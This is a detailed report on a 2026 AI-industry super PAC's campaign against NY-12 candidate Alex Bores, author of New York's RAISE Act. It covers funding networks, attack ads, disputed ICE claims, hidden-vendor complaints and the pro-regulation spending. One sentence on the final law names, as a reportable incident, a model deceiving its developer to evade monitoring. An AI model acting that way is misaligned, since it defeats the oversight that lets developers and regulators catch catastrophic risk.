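# Leading the Future's campaign against Alex Bores over the RAISE Act

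## What is Leading the Future, and why did it choose Alex Bores?

Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, lost the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district (NY-12) on June 23, 2026, to fellow Assembly member Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote. According to Fortune (2026), Leading the Future, a political network funded by AI investors and executives, had spent about $8 million against Bores, while groups that favour AI regulation had spent about $19 million supporting him.

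The seat is in upper and midtown Manhattan, and its incumbent, Jerry Nadler, was retiring. Newsday (2026) described the district as one of the wealthiest and most Democratic in the country, so the winner of the Democratic primary usually wins the seat. The race attracted AI money because of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), a New York law that sets safety and reporting duties for developers of the most capable AI models. Bores was its lead sponsor in the Assembly, and Lasher co-sponsored it.

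### One parent, two party labels

Under US campaign law, a super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but it may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. It pays for independent expenditures, mostly advertisements that urge a vote for or against a candidate, and reports its spending and donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). The ban on coordination barely limits a group that only wants a candidate to lose, because it doesn't need to work with any campaign.

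Leading the Future registered as a super PAC in August 2025 and has several affiliates. Think Big, which paid for the ads against Bores, works in Democratic primaries, and American Mission works in Republican ones. Build American AI is a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy and does not have to name its donors. In the first quarter of 2026, the parent committee gave $5 million each to Think Big and American Mission and $3 million to a state-level committee in Florida, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

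This arrangement lets one set of donors tailor its ads to each party's voters. The Texas Tribune reported that American Mission spent about $747,000 to help Chris Gober, a lawyer running in a Republican primary in Texas. One of its ads called Gober a "MAGA warrior" and did not explicitly mention artificial intelligence. By then, American Mission's parent was also paying for ads aimed at Manhattan Democrats.

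Leading the Future's named donors are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and Anna Brockman; Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data analysis company Palantir; the angel investor Ron Conway; and the AI software company Perplexity. OpenAI itself is not among them, although press accounts often treated the race as a fight between OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $50 million for the 2026 elections, and the Brockmans gave $25 million.

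Totals for the network vary a good deal, mainly because some seem to include promised money. *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that the backers were putting $100 million behind the effort at its launch. The group said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), while the Texas Tribune put the sum raised between August and December at a little over $50 million.

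The larger figure comes from the group itself and probably includes pledges, and perhaps money for the nonprofit. The smaller one appears to be cash received. There was a similar gap the following spring. In April 2026 the network announced more than $140 million for itself and its affiliates, but the parent had taken in only $25 million that quarter, all of it from Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. Together with the 2025 receipts, that comes to more than $75 million. $50 million is the safer estimate for the months when the network chose Bores and began attacking him, and it was still far more than any House primary needs.

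### The Fairshake model

Two political consultants, one from each party, run Leading the Future. Josh Vlasto worked for Senator Chuck Schumer and for then-Governor Andrew Cuomo of New York. Zac Moffatt was digital director for Mitt Romney's presidential campaign and went on to lead Targeted Victory, whose clients include the Republican National Committee. Vlasto has also been a spokesman and strategist for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Leading the Future is modeled on Fairshake, and Andreessen Horowitz was also one of Fairshake's largest donors.

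Fairshake's record in the 2024 elections explains the appeal. It spent $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democrat who then lost California's Senate primary, and helped to unseat Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a Democratic senator and crypto sceptic. It also supported friendly candidates in both parties. CNBC reports that Fairshake spent $200 million. NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms* reports that crypto super PACs spent over $130 million, but that figure covers only the general elections. Congress has since passed a major law on stablecoins, digital tokens pegged to an ordinary currency. NOTUS noted that two Democratic senators backed by the industry, Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego, voted for landmark crypto legislation.

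Ian Vandewalker, who studies political money at New York University's Brennan Center for Justice, told The Texas Tribune that lawmakers may become afraid of angering an industry that will presumably spend again at the next election. If that is right, a few well-publicised defeats could influence legislators whom the industry never spends against. The industry could then have reason to spend more on defeating one opponent than that seat alone would justify.

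### Bores and the first version of the RAISE Act

Bores grew up on Manhattan's Upper East Side and has a master's degree in computer science from Georgia Tech. He worked at Palantir from 2014 to 2019, a job that attack ads later targeted, and has sat in the Assembly since January 2023. He announced his run for Congress in October 2025, four months after the legislature passed his AI bill. Andrew Gounardes, its sponsor in the state Senate, compared its safety plans to a car's seatbelts and airbags in *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025).

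The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as the legislature passed it, applied to "frontier models". A model counted as one if its training took more than 10^26 computational operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. Smaller models trained on a frontier model's outputs also counted if their own computing cost more than $5 million. Developers had to write a safety protocol, publish it with redactions, and record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

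The bill's most demanding clause barred large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or through criminal conduct by an AI system acting without meaningful human intervention. It did not define "unreasonable", and Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that this gave the state's attorney general extraordinary discretion. The objection has some merit, because before each release a company would have had to guess how the attorney general might later judge the risk, and a repeat violation carried a penalty of up to $30 million.

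### What the governor changed

Governor Kathy Hochul sought major changes to the bill before signing it on December 19, 2025. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) described a draft in which she replaced the bill's text, almost word for word, with that of SB 53, California's 2025 AI safety law. Technology lobbyists had argued that states should have uniform rules. City & State New York (2025) reported that talks stalled at first, but legislative leaders later won back some stronger provisions.

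She signed the June text together with an agreement to replace it. In a memorandum, she wrote that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed the replacement on March 27, 2026. The table compares the June bill with that final text, as the New York State Senate published it.

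| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Law as agreed in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that have trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing for such models | Main duties: frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Some duties: all frontier developers |
| Scale of harm | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
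| Safety documents | A published protocol and detailed test records | A published framework, a report with each new model, and regular summaries to the state of risks from internal use |
| Release of dangerous models | Banned where the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No equivalent ban |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours; within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
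| Maximum penalty | $10 million for a first violation, $30 million for later ones | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Start | 90 days after becoming law | January 1, 2027 |

The final law kept the 72-hour reporting deadline, which the sponsors emphasized. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) contrasts it with California's 15-day deadline. But the deadline now applies to fewer kinds of events. The June bill required developers to report a theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, while the final law requires a report only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. An incident with no casualties can still qualify if, outside a test, a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater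 risk of catastrophe.

The final law is clearly weaker, though it goes further in a few places. It counts smaller disasters, and it sets up an office, funded by the large developers, within the state's Department of Financial Services to write rules and receive reports. Bores called the signing "a major victory" in a statement carried by Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).

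### The announcement of November 2025

Leading the Future named Bores as its first target while the RAISE Act was still waiting for Hochul's decision. Bores (2026) recalls learning this by phone on November 16. The network promised to spend "millions" and three weeks later raised that to at least $10 million. Common Dreams, drawing on a CNBC report, wrote that the group had cited his sponsorship of the bill as its reason. Bores replied that if the donors were scared of regulation by people who understood their business, they were "telling on themselves". On November 17, The Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group that supported the bill, called the attacks "a badge of honor".

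The first ads ran the same week in December that Hochul sent back her rewrite. That timing put pressure on the bill as well as the candidate, but it is weak evidence that the ads influenced the governor. Lobbyists had been pressing for California's text by ordinary means, and others had already made the drafting objection in her memorandum.

### The argument over state laws

Leading the Future's main argument is that AI rules should be uniform across the country. When the network launched, Vlasto and Moffatt said their opponents wanted to "erect a patchwork of regulation" that would slow AI down and keep American workers from its benefits. Its spokesman Jesse Hunt told NOTUS the country needed a "clear, consistent national framework" to stay ahead of China.

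The strongest version of the argument is that a frontier model is the same product in every state. If each legislature sets its own thresholds and deadlines, a developer has to track all of them or follow the strictest everywhere, which lets one state's lawmakers make policy for the whole country. Engineers and lawyers spend time on compliance that Chinese competitors can spend on their models. Export policy and national security are already federal matters, so it is reasonable to want Congress to decide.

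New York and California are a small example of the problem, with deadlines of 72 hours and 15 days respectively. But New York ended up copying most of California's law, so a large developer that complies with one already meets most of the other's requirements.

A bigger problem is that the national framework does not exist. Eliminating the patchwork of state laws would require preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI supported, but the Senate removed it. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that December, and in the spring of 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws that imposed "undue burdens". In June, Newsday still found the industry essentially unregulated at the federal level.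 Preemption under those conditions would leave companies with very few rules. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, told CNBC that members of both parties disapproved of "preempting with nothing".

Bores denied that safety rules had to hold back progress. He told NOTUS that there were real concerns about AI, but that raising them was "not a call to throw the baby out with the bathwater", and that Americans should have a say in how such an important technology arrives. He described the network's $100 million as a venture capital investment whose returns "could be trillions". He also wanted Congress to adopt more safety rules for AI development, chatbots and data centers, and offered the RAISE Act as an example of his approach. Both sides wanted federal legislation but disagreed about how strict it should be, and Bores could help write it if elected.

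### Accepting the law and opposing its author

In the summer of 2026, Vlasto denied to CNBC that Leading the Future was against state laws and pointed to its support for New York's RAISE Act. Yet the group had just spent about $8 million to defeat Bores, who wrote the law. According to CNBC, it objected to the stronger June version and to Bores for pushing it, and came to support the act once Hochul had brought it close to California's law. Newsday portrayed the group as more reluctant, writing shortly before the primary that it had "acceded" to the modified law and still called Bores's views extreme.

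The two positions are compatible. A New York law that closely follows California's does little harm to the goal of uniform rules, but a member of Congress who would have preferred the June bill might try to make something like it the national standard. This explains the scale of the spending less well, since Lasher had put his name to the same bill and attracted no comparable attack. Bores's own explanation was deterrence, and he warned that the campaign against him would discourage other state lawmakers and members of Congress from taking on the industry. That fits both the Fairshake precedent and the choice of district. Morten Bay, a research fellow at the University of Southern California, told Newsday that such a liberal seat was an odd investment for groups friendly to Trump.

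Vlasto gave another reason as the primary approached. He said the network had warned "from day one" that Anthropic, its investors and the groups it funded would spend millions to send Bores to Congress. Groups with Anthropic money did spend large sums, but most of that spending came well after November 2025, so it cannot be why the network first targeted Bores. At most, the network was acting on a prediction that its own attack helped bring about, because Public First, the main opposing network, was created to counter Leading the Future.

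## What did the ads say, what did they cost, and how did Bores answer?

Before the ads appeared, Bores told a reporter that Leading the Future would not attack him over AI, "because they're in the wrong". Polls showed broad support for AI safety rules, so he expected the group to pick an issue that would hurt him more with Manhattan Democrats. He was mostly right, according to Politico's *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026).

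### From the RAISE Act to immigration

The first ad was the exception. Think Big released the 42-second video in December 2025, while Hochul was still deciding what to do with the RAISE Act. Over ominous music, the ad warned of "a chaotic patchwork of state rules" that would stifle new technology, put New Yorkers out of work and leave the public no safer. It also showed Bores's face superimposed on the state capitol.

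The video also tied Bores to effective altruism, a movement that uses data to decide where charity will do the most good. Some of its members think unchecked AI threatens humanity's survival. The ad showed a New York Times story about a fundraiser for Hochul that Bores had co-hosted, with "proponents of effective altruism" among the guests. It then showed Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency executive and major donor to the movement who had been convicted of fraud. Vlasto told Politico that he had put Bankman-Fried in an orange jumpsuit for the ad. He wanted voters to see Bores as an "outlier" and part of a "doomer" ecosystem.

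The first half of that had some basis, since many of the AI safety groups whose supporters gave to Bores had grown out of effective altruism, but the link to Bankman-Fried was guilt by association.

Think Big paid $118,350 for the video on December 10, according to *Complaint* (2026), which the campaign finance watchdog Campaign Legal Center filed with the FEC. That is about 1.5 percent of what the network eventually spent against Bores.

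Six weeks later, Think Big switched subjects with a 30-second ad about Bores's years at Palantir, which supplies technology to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants. The narrator claimed that Bores had made "hundreds of thousands of dollars building and selling the tech for ICE". David Wright of CNN reported that the ad ended with "ICE is powered by Bores' tech. Manhattan is smarter than that." Think Big paid $326,002 on January 23 for cable, digital and print advertising.

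ICE raids were leading the news that week, and federal agents had killed two people in Minneapolis. Most of the primary candidates, including Bores, wanted to abolish ICE.

In early February, Leading the Future posted another Palantir ad on social media, this time pointing out that the company's employees were donating to Bores. Saltonstall (2026) reported in *Meet the UES Candidate Running to Represent Both the UES and UWS* that by the end of the month, mailers and television ads on the Upper West Side were calling him an "expert in hypocrisy". Two commenters on the article complained about how many text messages they were getting.

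Of these messages, only the December video is known to have been about AI regulation. This was typical of the AI industry's political advertising in 2026. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video ad campaigns and found that the AI-funded ones often did not mention AI. The groups that favour regulation also avoided the subject.

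Vlasto told Politico that the network had turned to immigration because ICE was "going to be a potent issue" in a Democratic primary, and that once the network entered a race it would "run the campaign that's most effective". Adam Billen of Encode AI, an advocacy group partly funded by AI skeptics, thought other legislators would learn from the December video what would make them a target, and from the January ad how unpleasant being a target would be.

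Billen may be right about the effect on legislators. But the ICE ad is poor evidence that its sponsors intended that effect, because a group that only wanted Bores to lose would have picked the same subject.

### Did Bores build technology for ICE?

The ad's evidence was Bores's LinkedIn page, shown on screen, and Palantir's well-known work for ICE. These establish where he worked and when. City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* confirmed that Palantir held an ICE contract during his time there. Politico reported that in his last year and a half at the company, Bores helped lead its strategic partnerships with the federal government. That role makes "selling" more plausible than it would be for an engineer who never dealt with government customers, but it doesn't show that he worked on the ICE contract.

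Bores said he never worked on Palantir's work for ICE. He did work on a Justice Department contract, but said he had declined to include immigration work in it. His name is also on a 2018 patent for a database system. His campaign said Palantir used that software to read big banks' loan data files for the Justice Department, not for ICE.

The patent points to the best argument for the ad, which is that if Palantir reused software from one customer to the next, an engineer could have helped ICE without being assigned to its contract. The Bores campaign's answer covers the patented system, but the only support for it is the campaign's own word. The answer does not settle whether anything else Bores worked on reached ICE, and Think Big produced no evidence that it did.

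The claim about money is also misleading. Five years' pay at Palantir could easily come to hundreds of thousands of dollars, but the ad treated it all as pay for ICE work. The ad could fairly have said that Bores stayed at Palantir for years while it sold technology to ICE, and many Manhattan Democrats would still have held that against him.

Bores's campaign sent Think Big a cease-and-desist letter over the weekend after the ad was placed, accusing it of "false and defamatory statements". The campaign also sent letters to the television stations. Stations may not censor a candidate's own ads, but they can refuse ads from outside groups, so a complaint can sometimes get an ad off the air. The campaign also accused Think Big of buying the airtime too late on a Friday for stations to pull the ad before Monday.

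Think Big kept the ad running. Vlasto responded by demanding that Bores disclose everything he had done at Palantir, including the products he worked on, the customers, whether ICE had used any of it, and his total pay. The questions were reasonable because Bores was campaigning on having left the company, but it was odd to ask them after running the ad, since Think Big needed the answers to support its claim. A cease-and-desist letter is only a demand, so neither side had to prove anything in court.

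Bores says he quit Palantir in 2019 over moral objections to its work for ICE, and Bloomberg Law (2026) described this account as a key part of his message. City & State noted that the controversy over Palantir and ICE had begun well before he left. If he left for other reasons, that would weaken his claim to have chosen principle over a job and strengthen the mailers' charge of hypocrisy, but it would not show that he had built anything for ICE.

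Bores in turn accused Leading the Future of hypocrisy for attacking his work at Palantir while being backed by Palantir's co-founder, Joe Lonsdale. Vlasto replied that Lonsdale had given to American Mission, the Republican affiliate, not to Think Big. The available filings are consistent with this. Campaign Legal Center found that American Mission had received $250,000 from a company apparently controlled by Lonsdale, while Think Big's money came from the parent committee and Ron Conway. Lonsdale's known donation therefore did not pay for the ICE ad, but he was still backing a network whose leaders thought work for ICE should disqualify a Democrat.

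### How the spending grew

Super PACs must report independent expenditures to the FEC within 48 hours, or 24 hours close to an election, so outsiders could follow the spending almost as it happened. The December and January ads together cost about $444,000. By mid-February the total was about $1.3 million, according to Politico, and at the start of May Campaign Legal Center put it at just over $2.4 million.

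Spending on the campaign reached about $7.6 million by mid-June, according to FEC filings, and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports a final total of $8.16 million. Roughly 70 percent of the money was spent in the last seven weeks, so although the early ads got most of the press coverage, voters would have seen far more of the campaign in May and June.

In an election-night statement carried by the public radio station WYSU (2026), Bores said his opponents had spent "over $10 million", as if the network had met its $10 million pledge. The reported expenditures were about $1.8 million below the pledge.

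Some of the gap could be real spending that does not count as an independent expenditure. By April, Think Big had spent $1.5 million on overheads such as polling, research and consulting, but that money covered all its races, several of them outside New York, and there is no public breakdown. The best figure for the ads and messages themselves is $8.16 million, and the full effort probably cost somewhat more.

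### The complaint about hidden vendors

Voters could find out who had financed the ads but not who had made them, because nearly all of Think Big's payments went to one company that nobody seemed to have heard of.

Think Big registered with the FEC on October 15, 2025. Fifteen days later, Lantern Production Consultants LLC was formed in Delaware. Its address was a rented mailbox in Sparks, Nevada, and it had no website and no other known political clients. By the end of April 2026, Think Big had paid it about $6.5 million, or 96.8 percent of the super PAC's spending. The stated purposes included polling, research, television and digital ads, direct mail, text messages and several kinds of consulting. American Mission had a similar arrangement with another Delaware company, formed on the same day as Lantern.

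Campaign Legal Center told the FEC on May 5 that this was illegal. Its theory is that Lantern did little or none of the work and passed Think Big's money on to the pollsters and ad makers, while Think Big's reports named only Lantern.

The law requires a political committee to name everyone it pays more than $200 in a year, with the date, amount and purpose of each payment. The committee does not always have to name the businesses its vendors pay. In 1983 the FEC told Walter Mondale's presidential campaign that it could list its media firm without listing the firm's own suppliers, because the firm was separate from the campaign, shared no staff with it, had negotiated its contract at arm's length, and expected to have other clients.

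Lantern looks very different because its only known client is Think Big, it appeared two weeks after Think Big did, and few real agencies offer so many services within weeks of opening. The FEC has also acted against committees that used a vendor to hide a payment. Woody Jenkins, a Senate candidate in Louisiana in 1996, used his media firm to pay a phone-bank company linked to the white supremacist David Duke, and later admitted that he did so to keep the company's name out of his FEC reports.

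The case against Think Big is weaker than the Jenkins case in one respect. Jenkins's media firm only passed on the money for the phone-bank work, but nobody outside the network knows what Lantern does or whether it has any staff. If Lantern plans the ads and hires the subcontractors itself, Think Big could argue that Lantern is a genuine vendor with one client.

How much that would help depends on how the commissioners read the rule. In 2022, three of them voted to dismiss a similar complaint against Donald Trump's campaign committee, partly because they thought a committee had to name subcontractors only when the vendor was merely a conduit. Campaign Legal Center thinks that reading is wrong and was still challenging the dismissal in court when it filed its complaint against Think Big.

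Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* suggests that vendors such as pollsters may have wanted their names hidden to avoid bad publicity, or trouble with politicians who expect consultants to work for only one party. That is a guess, but a sensible one for a network that was hiring on both sides. The names also matter because a firm that works for both a super PAC and a candidate can become a channel for illegal coordination, which is hard to check for without knowing who the firms are.

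The FEC could not open a formal investigation or impose a penalty because both require four commissioners, and by May it had had fewer than four for more than a year. That month, NOTUS expected a similar complaint against another group to wait many months and possibly years.

The network continued the practice, and by late October it had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of The Intercept's analysis of FEC records. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment, and the charge remained an allegation.

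### Turning the attack into a credential

Bores admitted that the November announcement rattled him at first. But he was one of more than half a dozen candidates, several of them better known, and he quickly saw that a powerful enemy would set him apart. At a workshop in Washington on the day of the announcement, he said he appreciated how straightforward the super PAC was about its reasons, and that he forwarded its threats to his constituents. In an interview with Wired that month, he thanked the group "for their partnership in raising up the issue" of AI regulation.

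He kept to this answer for the rest of the campaign. In February he told Saltonstall that every candidate in the race was promising to fight Donald Trump, but that Trump's biggest donors were fighting back only against him. The Nation (2026) noted that his website displayed a New York Times headline calling him "A Congressional Candidate Feared by the Tech Oligarchs". A week before the primary, Bores wrote in the same magazine that Leading the Future's spending was "in its way, a credential". He compared himself to Franklin Roosevelt, who told a crowd in 1936 that he welcomed the hatred of his wealthy opponents.

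This was a good answer to the December video, which was about his bill, but it was less useful against the ICE ad. A voter worried about Palantir may not care who paid for the ad, so Bores had to argue about his employment history as well as about AI.

The attention probably helped Bores raise money, though it is hard to say how much he would have raised anyway. In the last quarter of 2025, he raised about $420,000 from donors affiliated with AI safety groups and $364,000 from employees of major AI labs, according to Politico. Bores said that many people in the industry wanted reasonable regulation. Vlasto saw support from the AI safety world as evidence that Bores belonged to a fringe movement.

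Critics also objected that, as of February 2026, only 12 percent of contributions to Bores had come from within the district. The criticism is fair, since Bores had said that ordinary New Yorkers were standing up to outside money, but it is weak coming from Leading the Future's side because that network's money came mostly from Silicon Valley.

In his June article, Bores wrote that Leading the Future's founders had "said publicly" that they wanted to "make an example" of him, but he gave no source, and the phrase seems to have come from other people. Bores himself had used it in February, in his own explanation of why the group continued its campaign after Hochul signed the bill. The New York Times wrote on May 1 that the super PAC "is trying to make an example of him", but its reporters were describing the group's aims in their own words.

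In its November announcement, Leading the Future used the word "example" to describe the bill, calling the RAISE Act "a clear example of the patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" that the group opposed. It is reasonable to infer from the group's conduct that it meant to frighten other politicians, but Bores presented that inference as something the group had admitted.

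## Who paid to defend Bores?

For three months after Leading the Future named Bores as its target, almost nobody spent outside money to help him. In February 2026, Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, put $450,000 into supporting him, according to *Anthropic-funded group backs candidate attacked by rival AI super PAC*. By the primary, the groups supporting him had outspent those attacking him by more than two to one.

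### Public First Action and its super PACs

Former members of Congress Brad Carson (Democrat, Oklahoma) and Chris Stewart (Republican, Utah) founded Public First Action in 2025. Its priorities include making AI companies more open with the public and controlling exports of AI chips, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026). The group opposes preemption of state laws unless a strong federal standard replaces them.

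Public First Action is a 501(c)(4), a kind of nonprofit that may do some political work and generally need not name its donors. Three super PACs are tied to it. Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC supports Republicans, and Public First PAC works with both parties. When a nonprofit gives money to a super PAC, the super PAC's donor list usually shows only the nonprofit's name. A donor to Public First Action can therefore help pay for an ad without appearing in any FEC report, unless they earmarked the gift for that purpose.

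Most of the money for Bores took this route. Jobs and Democracy PAC had raised $20.7 million by the end of September, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), which compiles FEC data. About $15.4 million of that, or three-quarters, came from Public First Action. Another $4 million came from Public First PAC, which discloses its donors. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reported that Public First PAC raised about $3.4 million in the second quarter of 2026, much of it from Anthropic executives and employees, and passed $3.3 million on to Jobs and Democracy PAC. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million.

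Vlasto complained of "dark-money groups" behind Bores, with some justification. Most of Leading the Future's super PAC money came from named donors, so voters could learn more about who paid for the campaign against Bores than about who paid to defend him. But they could learn more about who made the ads defending him. Jobs and Democracy reported paying a consulting firm, Bryson Gillette, for television and digital ads, while Think Big sent nearly all its payments through Lantern.

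Most of the money came in the last two weeks before the primary. Jobs and Democracy PAC had spent $3.9 million on Bores by June 9, according to its *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026). It spent at least another $9 million before the vote. Citation Needed's *Tech Influence Watch* (2026) lists purchases including television time, newspaper ads, digital billboards and a truck with a billboard on it.

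The group's ads seem to have contained little about AI policy. Winsome Marketing, a marketing firm's blog and a weak source, reported that they accused "right-wing billionaires" of trying to buy the seat and left out the fight over regulation. Like Think Big with its ICE ads, the group chose a subject that moves Manhattan Democrats. The accusation was at least close to the real dispute, since wealthy Trump donors were paying for the attacks. But voters who saw only these ads would not have learned that Bores's defenders also had AI money.

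### Smaller groups and individual donors

Dream NYC, a super PAC that supported only Bores, began with a few large gifts. Daniel Ziegler, a researcher at Anthropic, gave it $290,000 in December 2025 and February 2026, and Dylan Mavrides of the trading firm Jane Street gave $100,000, according to Transformer. By June 10 the group had spent $1.67 million, according to its report to the FEC (Dream NYC, 2026). That is about four times what it had raised by the end of March, so most of its money must have come later. Dream NYC had the same treasurer as Jobs and Democracy PAC, but this is weak evidence of common control because professional treasurers often serve several committees.

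Chris Larsen, the billionaire co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple, committed $3.5 million to defend Bores. ModernAction's *Chris Larsen invests $3.5 million in New York congressional race* (2026) dates the news to May 1. Larsen's super PAC, You Can Push Back, spent $3.3 million of it, according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026). In a statement quoted in *OpenAI's backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026), Larsen blamed "OpenAI's threats to make examples of candidates" who want regulation. The threats came from Leading the Future, which OpenAI does not fund. Larsen is also an investor in Anthropic, one of the companies that voters associated with the race.

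The last group to come to Bores's defense was Guardrails Alliance, which registered in May with support from the American Federation of Teachers, the American Association of University Professors and the Working Families Party, a small left-wing party influential in New York. On June 18, five days before the vote, it launched a $250,000 ad buy, according to *Tech Industry Defector in NY-12 Gets Boost From New Super PAC* (Wimbish, 2026). One of its ads did mention AI, blaming "AI oligarchs and one of Trump's biggest donors" for the attacks on Bores.

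Wimbish reported that the group had raised $5 million. But Citation Needed lists only $285,000 of spending for Bores, and the super PAC had less than $400,000 in the bank at the end of June. The $5 million probably includes pledges, or money for the nonprofit that launched alongside it.

Supporters also organized donations to the campaign itself. Users of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for the movement that Think Big's first ad had attacked, urged others to give Bores the legal maximum of $3,500 for the primary. One late appeal also asked readers to canvass, hold parties where guests would contact their friends, and search their address books for anyone in the district. It cited one supporter's estimate that 90 minutes of messaging had won about 17 votes. Some readers worried that a public donation to a Democrat would keep them out of government jobs under Trump, while others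 thought the risk was exaggerated.

Gifts of this size are small compared with a super PAC's budget, but a campaign gets more out of each dollar. It decides what its ads say, and in the weeks before an election it can buy television time at lower rates than outside groups pay.

### Adding up the spending

Published totals for the race range from $21 million to more than $40 million, mainly because they cover different things. Sledge counted the two main networks. AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*, a newsletter item based on FEC data, and Rogelberg's (2026) *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* also included the smaller groups. WYSU gave two totals. Gizmodo's *The New York Democratic Primaries Are Also a Battleground* used figures from AdImpact, a firm that tracks political advertising.

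| Total | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $21.3 million | Leading the Future's network ($8.16 million against Bores) and Public First's ($13.16 million for him) | Sledge |
| Over $23 million | Groups linked to OpenAI or Anthropic | WYSU |
| Over $26 million | Ads by outside groups, for or against any candidate | Gizmodo |
| $27.41 million | $8.15 million against Bores and $19.26 million for him, including the smaller groups | AInauten |
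| Over $29 million | All AI and technology groups, for and against Bores | WYSU |
| Over $40 million | All outside spending, for or against any candidate | Gizmodo |

AdImpact's $26 million figure is close to the AI totals only by coincidence. It covers advertising for every candidate, including ads for Lasher paid for with Michael Bloomberg's money, and excludes all other spending.

The sources agree closely on how much was spent against Bores but differ on how much Jobs and Democracy PAC spent for him. On December 1, 2026, Transformer put the PAC's spending for Bores at $15.03 million, almost $1.9 million more than the $13.16 million in Sledge's count. The PAC's accounts are consistent with either figure, because it had spent about $20 million in all by the end of September.

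Double counting may explain the gap. Citation Needed lists six digital ad purchases of $294,142 between June 15 and 17, five of $114,285 on June 16, and three other sets of identical payments. If each set were a single payment, the total would fall by about $2.5 million. Some of the repeats could be separate instalments, so the reduction may be smaller.

Jobs and Democracy PAC's treasurer told the FEC in an August 5 letter, *Response to Request for Additional Information* (2026), that a vendor had fully refunded one digital ad purchase but that the filing software still listed the original amount as an independent expenditure. The FEC had also questioned whether some of the committee's reports were late, and the treasurer promised better procedures.

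The four groups' reported spending for Bores totals about $18.4 million with the lower figure for Jobs and Democracy, or about $20.3 million with the higher one. The widely reported $19.26 million lies between the two, so "about $19 million for and $8 million against" is a fair summary. WYSU's $29 million is harder to reproduce, because even the higher figure gives a total of only $28.4 million for both sides.

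### What Anthropic's restriction could ensure

Anthropic announced its first gift of $20 million to Public First Action on February 12, 2026. The title of Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) suggests that some press coverage took it for election money. But when Anthropic (2026) announced a second $20 million on July 21, it wrote that both gifts were for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate". The second gift came four weeks after the primary, so only the first could have made a difference to Bores.

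A restriction like this can control where particular dollars go. Public First Action could keep Anthropic's money in a separate account and show that none of it reached a super PAC. It also had enough money from other sources to fund one. Carson told Brown and colleagues that the group had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organizations before Anthropic gave anything, which is about twice what the group later gave Jobs and Democracy.

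But the restriction doesn't apply to money from other donors. Suppose a nonprofit has $30 million and plans to spend $20 million on education and $10 million on elections. A company then gives it $20 million for education only. The nonprofit can spend the company's money on education, as promised, and move $10 million of its own from education to elections. This doubles its election spending to $20 million and still leaves $30 million for education.

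How much money Anthropic's gift freed up for Bores depends on how much Public First Action would have spent on education without the gift, which outsiders cannot know. If the group would have spent very little, the gift mostly paid for extra education and freed up little for Bores.

The gift could also allow more political spending. Under tax law, a 501(c)(4) cannot have politics as its main activity, and lawyers commonly advise keeping it below half of total spending. Under that advice, each extra dollar a group spends on education lets it spend nearly another dollar on politics.

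The personal gifts are better evidence of a link between Anthropic and the ads. Amodei's $1 million went to a super PAC that passed almost everything it raised that quarter to Jobs and Democracy, which spent most of its money on Bores.

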